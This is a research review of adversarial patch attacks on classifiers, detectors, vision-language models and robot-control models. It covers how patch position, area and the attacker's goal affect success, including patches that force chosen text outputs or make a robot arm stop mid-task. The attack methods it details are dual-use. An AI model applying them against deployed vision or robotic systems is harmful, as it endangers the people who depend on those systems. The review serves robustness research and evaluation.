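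On traffic signs, training against patches in one corner gave almost no protection against patches elsewhere. It did worse than training with squares of random colours in random places, which left an error rate of 79.9% against the strongest attack. Training against patches in optimised positions cut the error rate to 10.6% without reducing accuracy on clean images. It worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the attack still succeeded on nearly half of the images.

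When computing time is limited, training with random patch positions can work better than searching for positions. With a budget of 50 forward passes for each training attack on CIFAR-10, the network trained with random positions had an error rate of 35.7% under the strongest attack, compared with 56.5% for the full position search. The full search used most of its passes to test moves, leaving only ten steps for improving the pixels. On GTSRB, the best network at this budget came from a search that tried only one random direction per step.

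### Random positions that the attacker knows

The "random" columns in the table describe stationary patches. Rao and colleagues drew each position before they optimised the pixels, so every patch was made for the position where it was used. Reading the columns as results for moving patches would wrongly suggest that an unknown position helps the attacker, raising the error rate on the ordinary traffic-sign network from 12.5% to 95.4%.

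They also made 33 attempts per image, and a single success was enough. Each attempt used a new random position, so the attack amounted to a crude position search, which explains why the result comes so close to the 98.8% for optimised positions. The fixed-position attack also had 33 attempts, but all in the same corner. A photograph of a traffic sign mostly shows background near the corner, so the network had probably learned to give that area little weight.

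A "random" position is often one that is drawn once and then kept fixed. Karmon and colleagues, in their single-image runs, and Naseer and colleagues, in their large test, drew one position per photograph and then optimised a patch for it. Rao and colleagues also made universal patches, but they drew a random starting position and kept it for all images, so these patches were stationary too.

Testing a moving patch requires drawing new positions after the pixels are final. Bailey and colleagues draw a position uniformly at random for each image in a batch during optimisation, and do the same for the test. Using random positions in only one of the two stages measures something different. Optimising a patch at random positions and testing it in one corner, as with the universal patches of Karmon and colleagues, gives a result only for that corner. Optimising it at one position and testing it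 at others measures how well it works when shifted, and it often works very badly.

### One patch for every position

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, measure directly how far a patch's success depends on its position. Their attack, VRAP, makes a patch for one photograph, so the position is the main thing the attacker does not know. They paste the finished patch at every fifth pixel in both directions and count the errors:

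position irrelevant rate = positions where the classifier is wrong / all positions tested

For one photograph, this is the average of S(p, l) over a grid of positions. Before each step, VRAP searches near the current position for the one where the patch works worst, then improves the patch there rather than maximising the average. The ideal is to maximise the minimum of S over positions, which is stricter because a patch that works at its worst position works everywhere. However, VRAP only searches up to ten pixels away along each axis.

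VRAP patches also have to look like an ordinary picture, such as a logo, so each pixel may change by only a limited amount. With the largest patches and the loosest pixel limit, the position irrelevant rate was close to 100% on one classifier, VGG-16, and around 80% on three others. At the patch's final position after optimisation, the attack success rate was above 90% on all four. An unknown position therefore lowered the attack's success on three of the classifiers but made very little difference on VGG-16.

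These results are for an untargeted attack on 100 photographs. The rate also includes photographs that the classifier gets wrong without any patch, which made up 5% to 10% of the full test set. Wang and Wang give the patch size as 0.3 relative to the image. The patch covered 9% of the image if this refers to side length, or 30% if it refers to area.

In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) compared stationary and moving universal patches, each 100 by 100 pixels (5.78% of the image) and designed to make the detector YOLOv3 miss every object. They measured success as the average share of objects that vanished, compared with the same image containing a plain white square. The stationary patch, in the centre of the image, reached 95%. Patches optimised and tested at random positions reached between 72.1% and 73.5%, which is clearly lower, but one pattern could still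 achieve most of the effect of a separate pattern for each position.

Other experiments show no gap because the attacks nearly always succeed. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) lowered the accuracy scores of two detectors from 75.10% and 65.7% to below 1%, and described the effect as independent of location. All the attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table above succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. The patches in these experiments were large enough for every case tested, so a difference in the area needed would only appear with smaller patches.

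In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) optimised a separate patch for each corner of a robot's external camera view, with each patch covering about 6.5% of the model's input. Each of the four patches reduced the robot's task success to 0%. Copies of the top left patch had almost no effect in the other corners. They did not optimise a single patch for all four corners, so how much less effective a moving patch would be there is unknown.

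A patch that physically moves takes more than one position within a single trial, rather than one known or randomly drawn position. The attack's success then depends on how the system combines its frames.

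## How attack success rises with patch area

Larger patches usually succeed more often, but the success rate does not rise in proportion to area. In most experiments, the rate is low for very small patches, climbs steeply over a narrow range of sizes, and levels off near 100%. The sizes at which it climbs depend on the model, the attack, and how the researchers measure size and success.

### Units of size

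Most papers give patch size as either the side of a square patch in pixels or its share of the image. Doubling the side quadruples the area, so the same results can look steep or gradual depending on which measure is plotted. For a vision transformer, the number of tokens the patch covers may also matter. The table assumes each token covers 16 by 16 pixels.

| Patch side | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Share of a 416 × 416 image | Tokens touched in the 224 × 224 image |
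|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.13% | 0.04% | 1 to 4 |
| 16 pixels | 0.51% | 0.15% | 1 to 4 |
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 0.6% | 4 to 9 |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 2.4% | 16 to 25 |
| 128 pixels | 32.7% | 9.5% | 64 to 81 |

It is easy to make mistakes when converting between these units. For example, Kimhi and colleagues describe a 10 by 10 pixel patch as barely 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, but it covers 0.2%.

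The share of the input a patch covers also depends on whether the patch is added before or after the image is resized. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, pasted patches of a fixed pixel size onto photographs before the images were scaled to the model's input size. If a photograph's shorter side is 448 pixels and the model's input size is 224, a 64-pixel patch shrinks to 32 pixels and covers 2% of the input instead of 8.2%.

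Studies of person detection often scale the patch to the person. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) made each side of the patch half as long as the shorter side of the box around the person. If the box is three times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers 8.3% of it. If that box fills a tenth of the picture, the patch covers 0.8% of the picture.

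### What counts as a success

Counting every wrong label as a success inflates a patch's success rate, because the count includes photographs the classifier would have mislabeled anyway. If a classifier mislabels 25% of photographs without a patch, a patch that does nothing has a success rate of 25%. A patch that makes the classifier mislabel 40% of the photographs it would have got right, and corrects none of the others, has a success rate of 25% + 0.4 × 75% = 55%. Kimhi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only photographs that the classifier labels correctly without a patch.

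A larger patch also hides more of the image behind it. The usual control is a blank patch of the same size in the same place. If the blank patch were a different size, the curve of attack success against patch area would partly reflect how well the model copes with missing pixels.

There are several ways to use this control. Pavlitskaya and colleagues scored each image against their white square as follows:

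success = max(0, 1 − objects found with the patch / objects found with the white square)

If the detector finds eight objects with the white square and two with the patch, the attack scores 75% on that image. The researchers found no significant difference when they used squares of other colours.

Liang and colleagues compared six detectors with five small vision-language models that draw a box around a person on request. They counted only the pictures in which a model still found the person behind a grey square. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, the grey square makes a model fail on 60, and the adversarial patch makes it fail on the same 60 and 30 more. The raw success rate is 90%, but this includes the 60 failures that the grey square also causes. Subtracting the two rates gives 30%, which understates the pattern's strength because the model found the person behind the grey square in only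 40 pictures. The patch made the model fail on 30 of those 40, so the conditional rate is 75%. This rate has a drawback for size curves because fewer pictures qualify as the grey square grows, so different points on the curve can be based on different pictures.

The precision required of a box can affect the measured success rate more than either correction. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches a threshold. When Liang and colleagues raised this threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with the same patch at the same size, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. Against PaliGemma 2 it rose only from 55.2% to 68.6%, because that model mostly failed by drawing no box, which counts as a failure at any threshold.

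In a targeted attack, a blank patch is an easy control to beat because it rarely produces the chosen label. An ordinary picture of the target is a harder control. For example, a picture of a cake may produce the label "cake" because the image then contains a cake.

### Measured curves

Brown and colleagues plotted targeted success against the size of their "toaster" patch. For each size, they drew a separate random sample of 400 photographs and put the patch at a random place in each, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, did much worse than the optimised patches. According to *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), the plot shows that patches covering less than 10% of the image did not reach a high success rate on a network that wasn't used to optimise them.

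Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested patches from 20 by 20 to 140 by 140 pixels in images of 416 by 416 pixels. Below 60 by 60 pixels, or 2.1% of the image, attack success never exceeded 50%. At 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78%, it passed 90%, and larger patches added little. These figures come from only eight test images, so the sizes at which success rises are approximate. The figures probably describe stationary patches, since moving patches of 100 by 100 pixels in the same study stayed well below 90%.

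Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) covered the widest range of patch sizes in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They trained a conditional GAN, a type of image generator, to turn an ordinary seed image into an adversarial patch that still resembles it. They tested the patches on a ResNet classifier with ImageNet photographs.

| Patch | Patch area | Any wrong label | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.13% | 19.32% | 5.45% |
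| 16 × 16 | 0.51% | 80.21% | 67.54% |
| 32 × 32 | 2.0% | 97.75% | 93.79% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 128 × 128 | 32.7% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The 19.32% success rate in the table's first row does not fit the paper's definition, which counts every wrong label among all photographs. ResNet-50 mislabels about 25% of them with no patch, so 19.32% would mean that the patch improved the classifier. The researchers may have left out photographs that the classifier already got wrong. The table also does not describe patches in arbitrary places, since its 32-by-32 row matches the paper's result for ResNet-50 with the patch on the spot that Grad-CAM, a saliency method, marked as most important. At random positions, the success rate on ResNet-50 was 4.98% for 32-by-32 patches and 8.73% for 64-by-64 ones.

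In Kimhi and colleagues' data, too, the effect of patch area depends on position. Shrinking the finished "plate" patch from 50 by 50 to 25 by 25 pixels, a quarter of the area, cut its success rate at random positions from 39% to 19%. At the best position in each photograph, the rate fell only from 84% to 79%, so an attacker who can try thousands of positions loses little by using a smaller patch.

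Iablochnikov and Rogachev optimised patches of two sizes for CLIP's image encoder, which many vision-language models use. For one target label, "cake", they counted how often the encoder ranked it first and how often it ranked it in the top five. They repeated the test with a plain picture of a cake.

| | 32 pixels: first choice | 32 pixels: top five | 64 pixels: first choice | 64 pixels: top five |
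|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 48.5% | 73.0% | 81.1% | 90.8% |
| Picture of a cake | 5.7% | 34.5% | 17.5% | 74.8% |

On the stricter criterion, the optimised patch succeeds far more often than the picture at both sizes. On the looser top-five criterion, the gap narrows considerably at 64 pixels, because a visible cake reasonably belongs among five guesses. Without the picture as a control, a top-five curve would greatly overstate the importance of the optimised pattern.

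The same study also tested the target's written name in place of an optimised pattern. When the text covered 10% of the photograph, "cake" was the top prediction in 18.6% of cases. The rate rose without a sudden jump, to 38.0% at 20% coverage, 61.1% at 40% and 83.4% at 60%. The text had to cover more than half of the photograph to match the success rate of the 64-pixel patch.

Newer attacks can be close to their maximum success rate at the smallest patch size tested. In *InfraPatch* (2026), a targeted attack on models adapted to infrared images, patches covering about 3%, 5% and 7% of the image succeeded against CLIP in 92.73%, 95.15% and 96.97% of cases. For BLIP-2, which generates descriptions, the rates were 76.67%, 86.00% and 89.67%. For both models, success must rise most steeply at sizes below 3%, which were not tested.

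### Size in optimisation and size in use

Researchers can resize one patch, as Kimhi and colleagues did, or optimise a new one for each size. A resized patch may fail because its pattern suits another size, even if a different pattern would have worked. In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) used printed T-shirts to try to separate the effect of area from the effect of an unsuitable pattern.

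Niederhut optimised one patch at 30% of the size of the box around a person and another at 20%, both against the detector YOLOv2. He had each printed on shirts at two sizes, 35 by 25 centimetres and 25 by 19 centimetres, so the smaller print had about half the area. One person wore each shirt two metres from a camera. He measured success as the share of about 200 video frames in which the detector missed the person.

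| Size in optimisation | Large print | Small print |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the box | 43% | 22% |
| 20% of the box | 0% | 2% |
| Checkerboard control | 0% | – |

Halving the printed area of the first patch halved its success. At the same printed size, the patch optimised at 30% succeeded in 43% of frames and the one optimised at 20% succeeded in none. Size during optimisation therefore made at least as much difference as size on the shirt, although Niederhut concludes that total area is the main factor. Niederhut suggests that useful gradients may be hard to find for very small patches, which would mean that the optimiser failed and that a good small pattern might still exist. The frames show one person on one pavement, so they are much weaker evidence than 200 independent trials.

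### Why the climb is steep

Each image has a smallest patch area at which the attack works, and the curve shows the share of images for which that area is below a given size. In the linear model described above, a patch with area a can shift the scores by at most about awn, for n inputs of average weight w. If the correct label leads by a margin m, the patch needs an area of at least m/(wn). When most images have margins within a factor of two of each other, the attack can go from working on almost none of them to working on almost all when the area doubles, which makes the patch's side only 41% longer.

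Real margins vary more than this, but attack success has risen very sharply with patch area in some robot experiments. In the TAPDreamer experiments, Lu and colleagues cut a robot's task success from 65.60% to 3.85% by enlarging the patch from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image. Attack success in this range also depends on chance in the optimisation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), another attack on robots, found the largest differences between repeated runs when the patch covered 2% to 3% of the image, and none at sizes where attack success had levelled off.

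Attack success does not always rise with patch area. Liang and colleagues varied the side of their patches from a quarter of the shorter side of the person's bounding box, normally its width, to the full length of that side. Success generally rose but sometimes fell. A larger patch made for one image can always match a smaller one by reproducing it and copying the original pixels around it, but a universal patch cannot, because those pixels differ from image to image. Its extra area always covers part of the original image, which can in principle weaken the attack.

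### Three explanations

A larger patch gives the optimiser more pixels to adjust, influences more of the model's internal features, and hides more of the object. These effects normally grow together, so a plot of attack success against patch area alone cannot show how much each contributes.

Hiding the object is the easiest effect to test separately. Yang and colleagues let a program choose the positions and shapes of plain grey rectangles to cover whatever mattered most. As a targeted attack, this almost always failed, even with more than 70% of the image covered, while textured patches covering about 10% succeeded on over 99% of images. Grey rectangles can remove evidence for the right answer, but they add none for a particular wrong one. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, made YOLO miss objects of a chosen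 category with patches that did not overlap them. When Lu and colleagues replaced their robot patches with random ones of the same sizes, task success stayed around 90%. Hiding the object can add to an untargeted attack, especially at a chosen position, but it cannot account for most of these results.

The case for free pixels starts from the same linear model. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let an attacker change only d of the n input values, chosen at random, each by at most ε. If the model is roughly linear, success should depend only on the product:

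success = g(ε · d/n)

Here g is some increasing function. Changing every value by 0.02 should then have the same effect as changing a tenth of them by 0.2. When the researchers plotted success against this product for three image datasets, the curves for different values of d almost coincided. Success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. These values were scattered and the changes to them were limited, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to a solid patch with unlimited changes. The experiment also can't separate the effect of free pixels from that of influence, because every value the attacker gains adds to both.

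*Eigenpatches* (2023) varied the detail in patches while keeping their size fixed. It rebuilt them from a limited number of principal components, the basic patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of finished patches. The first eight components already lowered the detector's accuracy noticeably, and using more lowered it further. Detail therefore affects attack success even when the area is constant.

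Niederhut instead covered a large area with little distinct detail, by optimising a small square that repeats across a whole shirt. The printed square measured 8 by 8 centimetres, about a fourteenth of the area of his large patch, but the detector missed the shirt's wearer in 89% of frames, compared with 43% for the patch. The difference is hard to explain by the number of free pixels alone. However, the shirt also covered more of the person, and he did not test a plain repeating pattern of the same size as a control.

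*PatchGuard* (2020), a paper on defences, offers a plausible mechanism for a patch's influence on the label. ResNet-50 computes a grid of local features and averages them before it chooses a label. Each feature depends on a window of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the usual 224-by-224 image, so even a small patch lies inside the windows of many features. If the patch makes some of these features very large, they can dominate the average. But a feature responds mainly to the centre of its window, so a larger patch, which comes close to the centre of more windows, can strongly affect more features.

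Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a defence that limits how large these features can become. At the usual patch size, the defended detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, was at least 53.01%, compared with 37.30% for the undefended one. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide (2.25 times the area), the defence no longer made a significant difference against patches optimised to beat it. This fits the idea that a larger patch can make up for weaker features by affecting more of them.

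Zhang and colleagues kept every patch at 300 by 300 pixels before pasting it, so that all sizes had the same number of adjustable values. This control is imperfect because pasting shrank the patches. Even the largest was at most about 176 pixels wide in the detector's 416-by-416 input, so it lost its finest detail, and smaller patches lost more. A better test would build patches of different areas from the same number of coloured blocks, make each block large enough for the model to resolve, and optimise the colours again for each size.

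In Iablochnikov and Rogachev's tests, an optimised four-pixel-wide frame around the image made "cake" the model's top prediction in 92.3% of cases, compared with 81.1% for the 64-pixel square. In a 224-by-224 image, the frame would cover slightly less area than the square (7.0% against 8.2%) and hide very little of the object, but it would touch 52 tokens, while the square would touch at most 25. This suggests that success depends more on how many tokens a patch touches than on how many pixels the attacker controls or how much of the object the patch hides. However, the frame always sits in the same place, which makes it easier to optimise than a square that has to work in many positions.

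### Comparing thresholds between studies

Ranking attacks by patch area would be misleading, as two results for ResNet-50 show. Kazoom and colleagues changed the classifier's answer in 80% of cases with a patch covering 0.5% of the image, while Kimhi and colleagues changed it in 39% with a patch ten times as large. The smaller patch came from a generator trained for the attack and was placed at a chosen spot, while the larger was a ready-made universal patch placed at random. We can't infer anything about the classifier from the difference in area, because both studies used the same type.

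Physical tests are even harder to compare. Niederhut printed three published clothing designs and filmed them under his own conditions. YOLOv2 detected the wearer in every frame, although the original paper for one design reported about 63% success against that detector. He had copied the designs from figures in the papers, and at least one print was probably smaller than the original, so the failures do not refute the earlier results. A difference in area between two attacks is informative only when the model, images, success criterion and placement rule are the same, and the researchers optimised a new patch for each size.

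## How the attacker's goal changes the area needed

An attacker may want the model to make any mistake, make one particular mistake, or output an exact sentence. More demanding goals should take larger patches, and a weak version of this claim can be proved without an experiment. If every output that satisfies goal A also satisfies goal B, then a patch that achieves A also achieves B, so B never needs more area than A. This holds for the best possible patches against one model, with the same images and placement rule.

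| Goal | What counts as success | Easier goal that it also satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Every label except the right one | – |
| A chosen label | One label on one image | Any wrong label |
| A chosen label on every image | One label, with one pattern for all images | A chosen label |
| Task failure | The robot does not finish its task | – |
| A chosen robot action | The robot does what the attacker picked | Task failure, in most cases |
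| An exact sentence | Every word as specified | Any change in the text |

The argument applies only to ranking goals within one kind of output. It doesn't apply to comparing a chosen label with a failed robot task, because no single output can be both. Even for robots, the ranking is only approximate. An arm that stands still throughout a trial always fails, but one that makes the attacker's chosen movement for a few steps may recover and finish the task.

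An attacker who wants a specific wrong label sometimes needs no more patch area than one who accepts any wrong label. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 10 for "dog", 8 for "wolf" and 1 for "toaster", and every 1% of the image that the patch covers can shift the difference between any two scores by 2 points. Getting any wrong label takes 1% of the image, because "wolf" is only 2 points behind "dog". An attacker who specifically wants "wolf" also needs 1%, while one who wants "toaster" needs 4.5%. A patch that must make the classifier label every photograph "toaster" has to overcome the largest score difference in the collection, and its single pattern may shift the scores less on some photographs than on others.

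### A patch the size of one token

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared untargeted and targeted attacks using a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which covered 0.5% of the image and exactly one token's square. They had white-box access and optimised a separate patch for each photograph, using only photographs that the models had classified correctly. For the targeted attack, they chose a random target category each time.

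| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small (vision transformer) | 61.5% | 24.9% |
| DeiT-tiny (vision transformer) | 63.3% | 32.3% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 30.6% | 7.4% |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 39.4% | 15.4% |

The targeted attack worked between a quarter and half as often as the untargeted one. The true gap may be wider, because the paper defines its success rate as the share of misclassified photographs and gives no separate definition for targeted attacks. The targeted results could therefore include photographs that received a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

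These figures compare success rates at equal area, so they don't show how much area each kind of attack needs to reach the same rate. With untargeted patches, a second square raised the rate on DeiT-small to 95.4%, and four squares, 2% of the image, reached 87.2% on ResNet50. Gu and colleagues don't report how the rate for targeted patches changes as squares are added. They left out universal patches because these rarely fool a model when they cover only one token.

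In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) tested both goals on seven models, also with one 16-by-16 patch per photograph, fixed in the top left corner. The target was always ImageNet category 0, a fish called the tench. They report the untargeted results as the accuracy remaining under attack, which the table below converts into the share of correct answers lost. The attacks in both columns used the same basic loss and 250 optimisation steps with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

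| Model | Patch area | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.5% | 39% | 39% |
| ViT-T | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| DeiT-T | 0.5% | 98% | 100% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 80% | 75% |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 96% | 43% |
| DeiT-B, larger input | 0.17% | 49% | 5% |
| ViT-B, larger input | 0.17% | 85% | 24% |

On ResNet50 and the two smallest transformers, forcing a chosen label was barely harder than causing any error. On DeiT-T, the targeted attack even did slightly better than the untargeted one. A patch that gets a dog labelled "tench" also gets it labelled wrongly, so the best possible untargeted patches would do at least as well as the best targeted ones. The untargeted optimisation must therefore have missed patches that the targeted one found.

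Without momentum in the optimiser, the targeted attack on DeiT-B succeeded in only 14.1% of cases, 42 percentage points below the untargeted attack. Adding momentum cut the difference to about 4 points with the same patch area, so much of the original gap came from the weak search rather than the stricter goal.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried smaller untargeted patches, so their results can be used to estimate how much extra area a targeted attack needs. All the figures here come from attacks with an added loss term that acts on the transformer's attention. On ViT-B, an untargeted 8-by-8-pixel patch turned 41% of correct answers wrong, while a targeted 16-by-16 patch succeeded 44% of the time, so forcing a chosen label took about four times the area. On DeiT-B, the ratio is below 1.3, because the targeted 16-by-16 patch reached 77%, between the 70% for an untargeted 14-by-14 patch and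 the 84% for an untargeted 16-by-16 patch. Both ratios are approximate, because a patch smaller than a token's square leaves some of the original image in that token, and a single target category may be unusually easy or hard for a given model.

### Why a wrong answer is easier than a chosen one

In a vision transformer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. Each weight depends on how well the receiving token's "query" vector matches the other token's "key" vector. The extra loss term moves the patch's key towards the queries, so that the other tokens take most of their information from the patch.

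This helped the untargeted attack much more than the targeted one. It lowered remaining accuracy from 3.1% to 0.1% on ViT-B, and from 13.2% to 1.9% on the version with a larger input. Targeted success on ViT-B rose only from 42.7% to 43.6%. Drawing attention away from the dog may be enough to lose the label "dog" but do little to determine which label replaces it. Lovisotto and colleagues instead suspect the basic loss, which can grow without limit in an untargeted attack but can only shrink to zero in a targeted one, so the two loss terms may need a different balance.

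Their experiments on DETR, a transformer-based object detector, support the first reading. One attack used only the attention term and ignored the detector's output. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut one version's average precision from 54.41 to 2.05. When the researchers restored the single attacked token's key to its clean value, precision rose back to 50.71. The effect was much weaker on another version, where precision fell from 53.00 to 29.52.

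When the same team did use a loss on DETR's output, they set the target to "background" for every box. This is formally a targeted attack, but the goal is for the model to detect nothing, which an attacker can achieve by hiding information from it. It is therefore hard to judge an attack's difficulty from the label "targeted" without knowing the target.

### Dictating text

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 possible answers. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has 50,000 possible answers for a single token, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) studies how much text an attacker can dictate.

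The attack bypasses pixels. A language model first turns each input token into a vector of d numbers, called activations, and Fort let the attacker add a perturbation to the vectors of the first a tokens. The target was a random string of t tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced exactly that string when it always chose the most probable next token. For each setting, Fort estimated the target length at which success falls to 50%, and found that it follows a simple rule:

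t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here f is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and n is the number of prompts, each with its own target string, that one perturbation has to handle. The constant κ is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate per controlled input token. It ranged from 24 for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million weights, to 128 for the 1.4-billion-weight version. Doubling the number of controlled tokens doubles the length of the output the attacker can dictate, and making one perturbation handle twice as many prompts halves it.

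Fort explains the rule by counting bits. In Pythia-1.4B, each vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits, or 32,768 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes about 15.6 bits, so 128 tokens take about 2,000 bits. The attacker therefore needs roughly 16 bits of input for each bit of output. This ratio was between 15 and 25 for all five Pythia models and between 27 and 49 for three others. When Fort replaced whole input tokens instead of changing their vectors, the attacker needed about eight input tokens for each output token, but the ratio in bits was within a factor of two of the ratio for activations. Fort takes this as support for the idea that adversarial attacks exist because inputs have many more dimensions than outputs.

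The same arithmetic greatly overestimates what a patch can do when it is applied directly to pixels. A 16-by-16 square contains 768 colour values of 8 bits each, or 6,144 bits. At 25 input bits per output bit, that should be enough to control about 15 tokens of text. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits, so the square should have about 25 times the capacity it needs. Yet Gu and colleagues' targeted patches of this size usually failed.

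This is probably because a patch's limited influence on the model constrains the attack before the number of bits in the patch does. Fort's method places no limit on the size of the perturbation, whereas a pixel can only range from fully dark to fully bright. The image encoder also limits the attacker. Fort points out that vision-language models insert image vectors among the text vectors, which provides a way to influence the activations, but an attacker using a patch can only insert vectors that the encoder produces from it.

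The proportions in the rule might still hold, so that a text twice as long would need twice the area. Testing this would require trying patches of several sizes with targets of several lengths on one vision-language model. The division by n is less likely to carry over unchanged. Fort demanded a different random string for each prompt, whereas an attacker with a universal patch usually wants the same sentence whatever the user asks. An ordinary sentence is also more probable than a random string.

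A newer attack, described by Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, targets models that return only text, with no probabilities or gradients. The program cuts the image into equal squares, blacks out each one in turn, and ranks the squares by how much the model's answer changes. It replaces the top square with noise and improves the noise by trying random changes. If the attack still fails, it adds the next square. The final number of squares measures how much area this particular search needs for each goal.

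Ai and colleagues define an untargeted success as any text that differs from the original answer, and a targeted success as an exact match with the chosen text. Under the first definition, changing "a dog on grass" to "a dog on the grass" would be a successful attack. But their program uses a similarity score, and stops once the answer is far enough from the original or close enough to the target. This makes the untargeted goal harder than its definition implies and the targeted goal easier, so the two are closer in difficulty.

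### Making a robot fail

Most tests of patch size on vision-language-action models count task failures. They usually run in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects in four groups of ten tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (August 2026) used it to test DURA, an attack that steers an image generator so that the patch looks like a natural picture. When the attack had white-box access to OpenVLA, a widely used open model, the failure rate stayed modest for patches covering up to 1% of the image, then reached 77% at 2%, 99% at 5%, and 100% at larger sizes.

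Some of these failures had other causes. On the same group of tasks, the robot failed 15.3% of the time without a patch and 27.0% with an ordinary picture in the patch's place. If an ordinary picture covering 2% of the image causes as many failures, the optimised pattern made the robot fail in about 68% of the trials the robot would otherwise have completed.

DURA's loss function is designed to make the robot perform a chosen action, such as standing still, but its curve of attack success against patch size counts every failed task as a success. The paper separately reports the share of time steps in which the robot performs the chosen action. In the main white-box experiments, the robot failed every task and performed the chosen action in 82.0% of steps, compared with 25.0% without a patch. Even in the group of tasks where this share was lowest, at 61%, the robot never finished a task. The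 paper does not plot this share against patch size, so it does not show how much more area an attacker needs to control the robot's action than to make it fail.

A simple calculation suggests that controlling a robot could require much more from a patch than making it fail. Suppose a task has ten stages that must all go right, and a patch has an independent 20% chance of spoiling each one. The robot then finishes the task only 11% of the time. An attacker who wants to dictate all ten stages with 90% reliability must control each stage about 99% of the time. Real robots can correct some mistakes, and a patch that works at one stage is likely to work at the next, so the true difference is probably smaller.

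Standing still is a good target for an attacker because the same action works at every stage of the task and guarantees failure. In one test, a real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. It stopped when the researchers put the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

In their work on patches that transfer between robot models, Lu and colleagues compared several earlier attacks using patches of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image. In the white-box tests with patches optimised on simulated scenes, OpenVLA completed 76.5% of tasks without a patch and 71.7% with random noise. The completion rate fell to between 0.0% and 0.5% with four untargeted patches, 10.3% with a fifth, and an average of 6.9% with patches aimed at a chosen action. These rates measure how well each objective causes failure, not how often the robot did what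 the attacker chose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* lists a failure rate of 99.8% for the same targeted method. Lu and colleagues' average covers versions aimed at different parts of the robot's movement, some of which may disrupt a task less than others.

The difference was clearer when the patches were transferred to OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA. The robot completed about 61% of tasks with the untargeted patches, compared with 74.5% and 78.25% with two targeted ones.

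### Optimising on a different model

The patches that Lu and colleagues designed for transfer became stronger more gradually than DURA's white-box patches. They optimised these patches on OpenVLA with footage of real robots, then tested them against OpenVLA-OFT in the simulator.

| Patch area | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No patch | 97.00% |
| 3% | 79.75% |
| 5% | 61.50% |
| 7% | 39.00% |
| 10% | 20.75% |

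Results for individual groups of tasks were less regular than the averages. In one of the four groups, success rose from 28% to 41% when the patch grew from 7% to 10% of the image. In another, success stayed between 74% and 86% for patches covering up to 7% of the image, then dropped to 6%. Each group had 100 trials, so chance explains part of this variation.

A 5% patch optimised on the same kind of footage cut the robot's success rate to 2.75% when used against versions of OpenVLA itself. The transferred patch did less damage even at 10%, so matching that result by transfer in this study would have taken more than twice the area. Part of this difference may be because OpenVLA-OFT is harder to attack, even for an attacker who can compute its gradients.

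Another experiment separates these two effects. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) built an untargeted attack called EDPA. It needs gradients only through the encoders that turn the image and the instruction into vectors. The attack pushes the image vectors away from their clean values and disturbs how closely they match the instruction. The researchers optimised patches covering 5% of the image, using the encoders of either the model under attack or its base model, the version before training on the LIBERO tasks. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four task groups.

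| Model under attack | No patch | Random noise | Patch from the base model | Patch from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT is harder to attack than OpenVLA, even when the attacker has access to its encoders. Without that access, the model's failure rate under attack drops by more than half. A patch from the base model has little more effect than random noise on π0, which has a different design. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a second camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each view and suggest that the additional view may make these models more robust. Failure rates rose on all three models as they increased the patch area from 2% to 10%.

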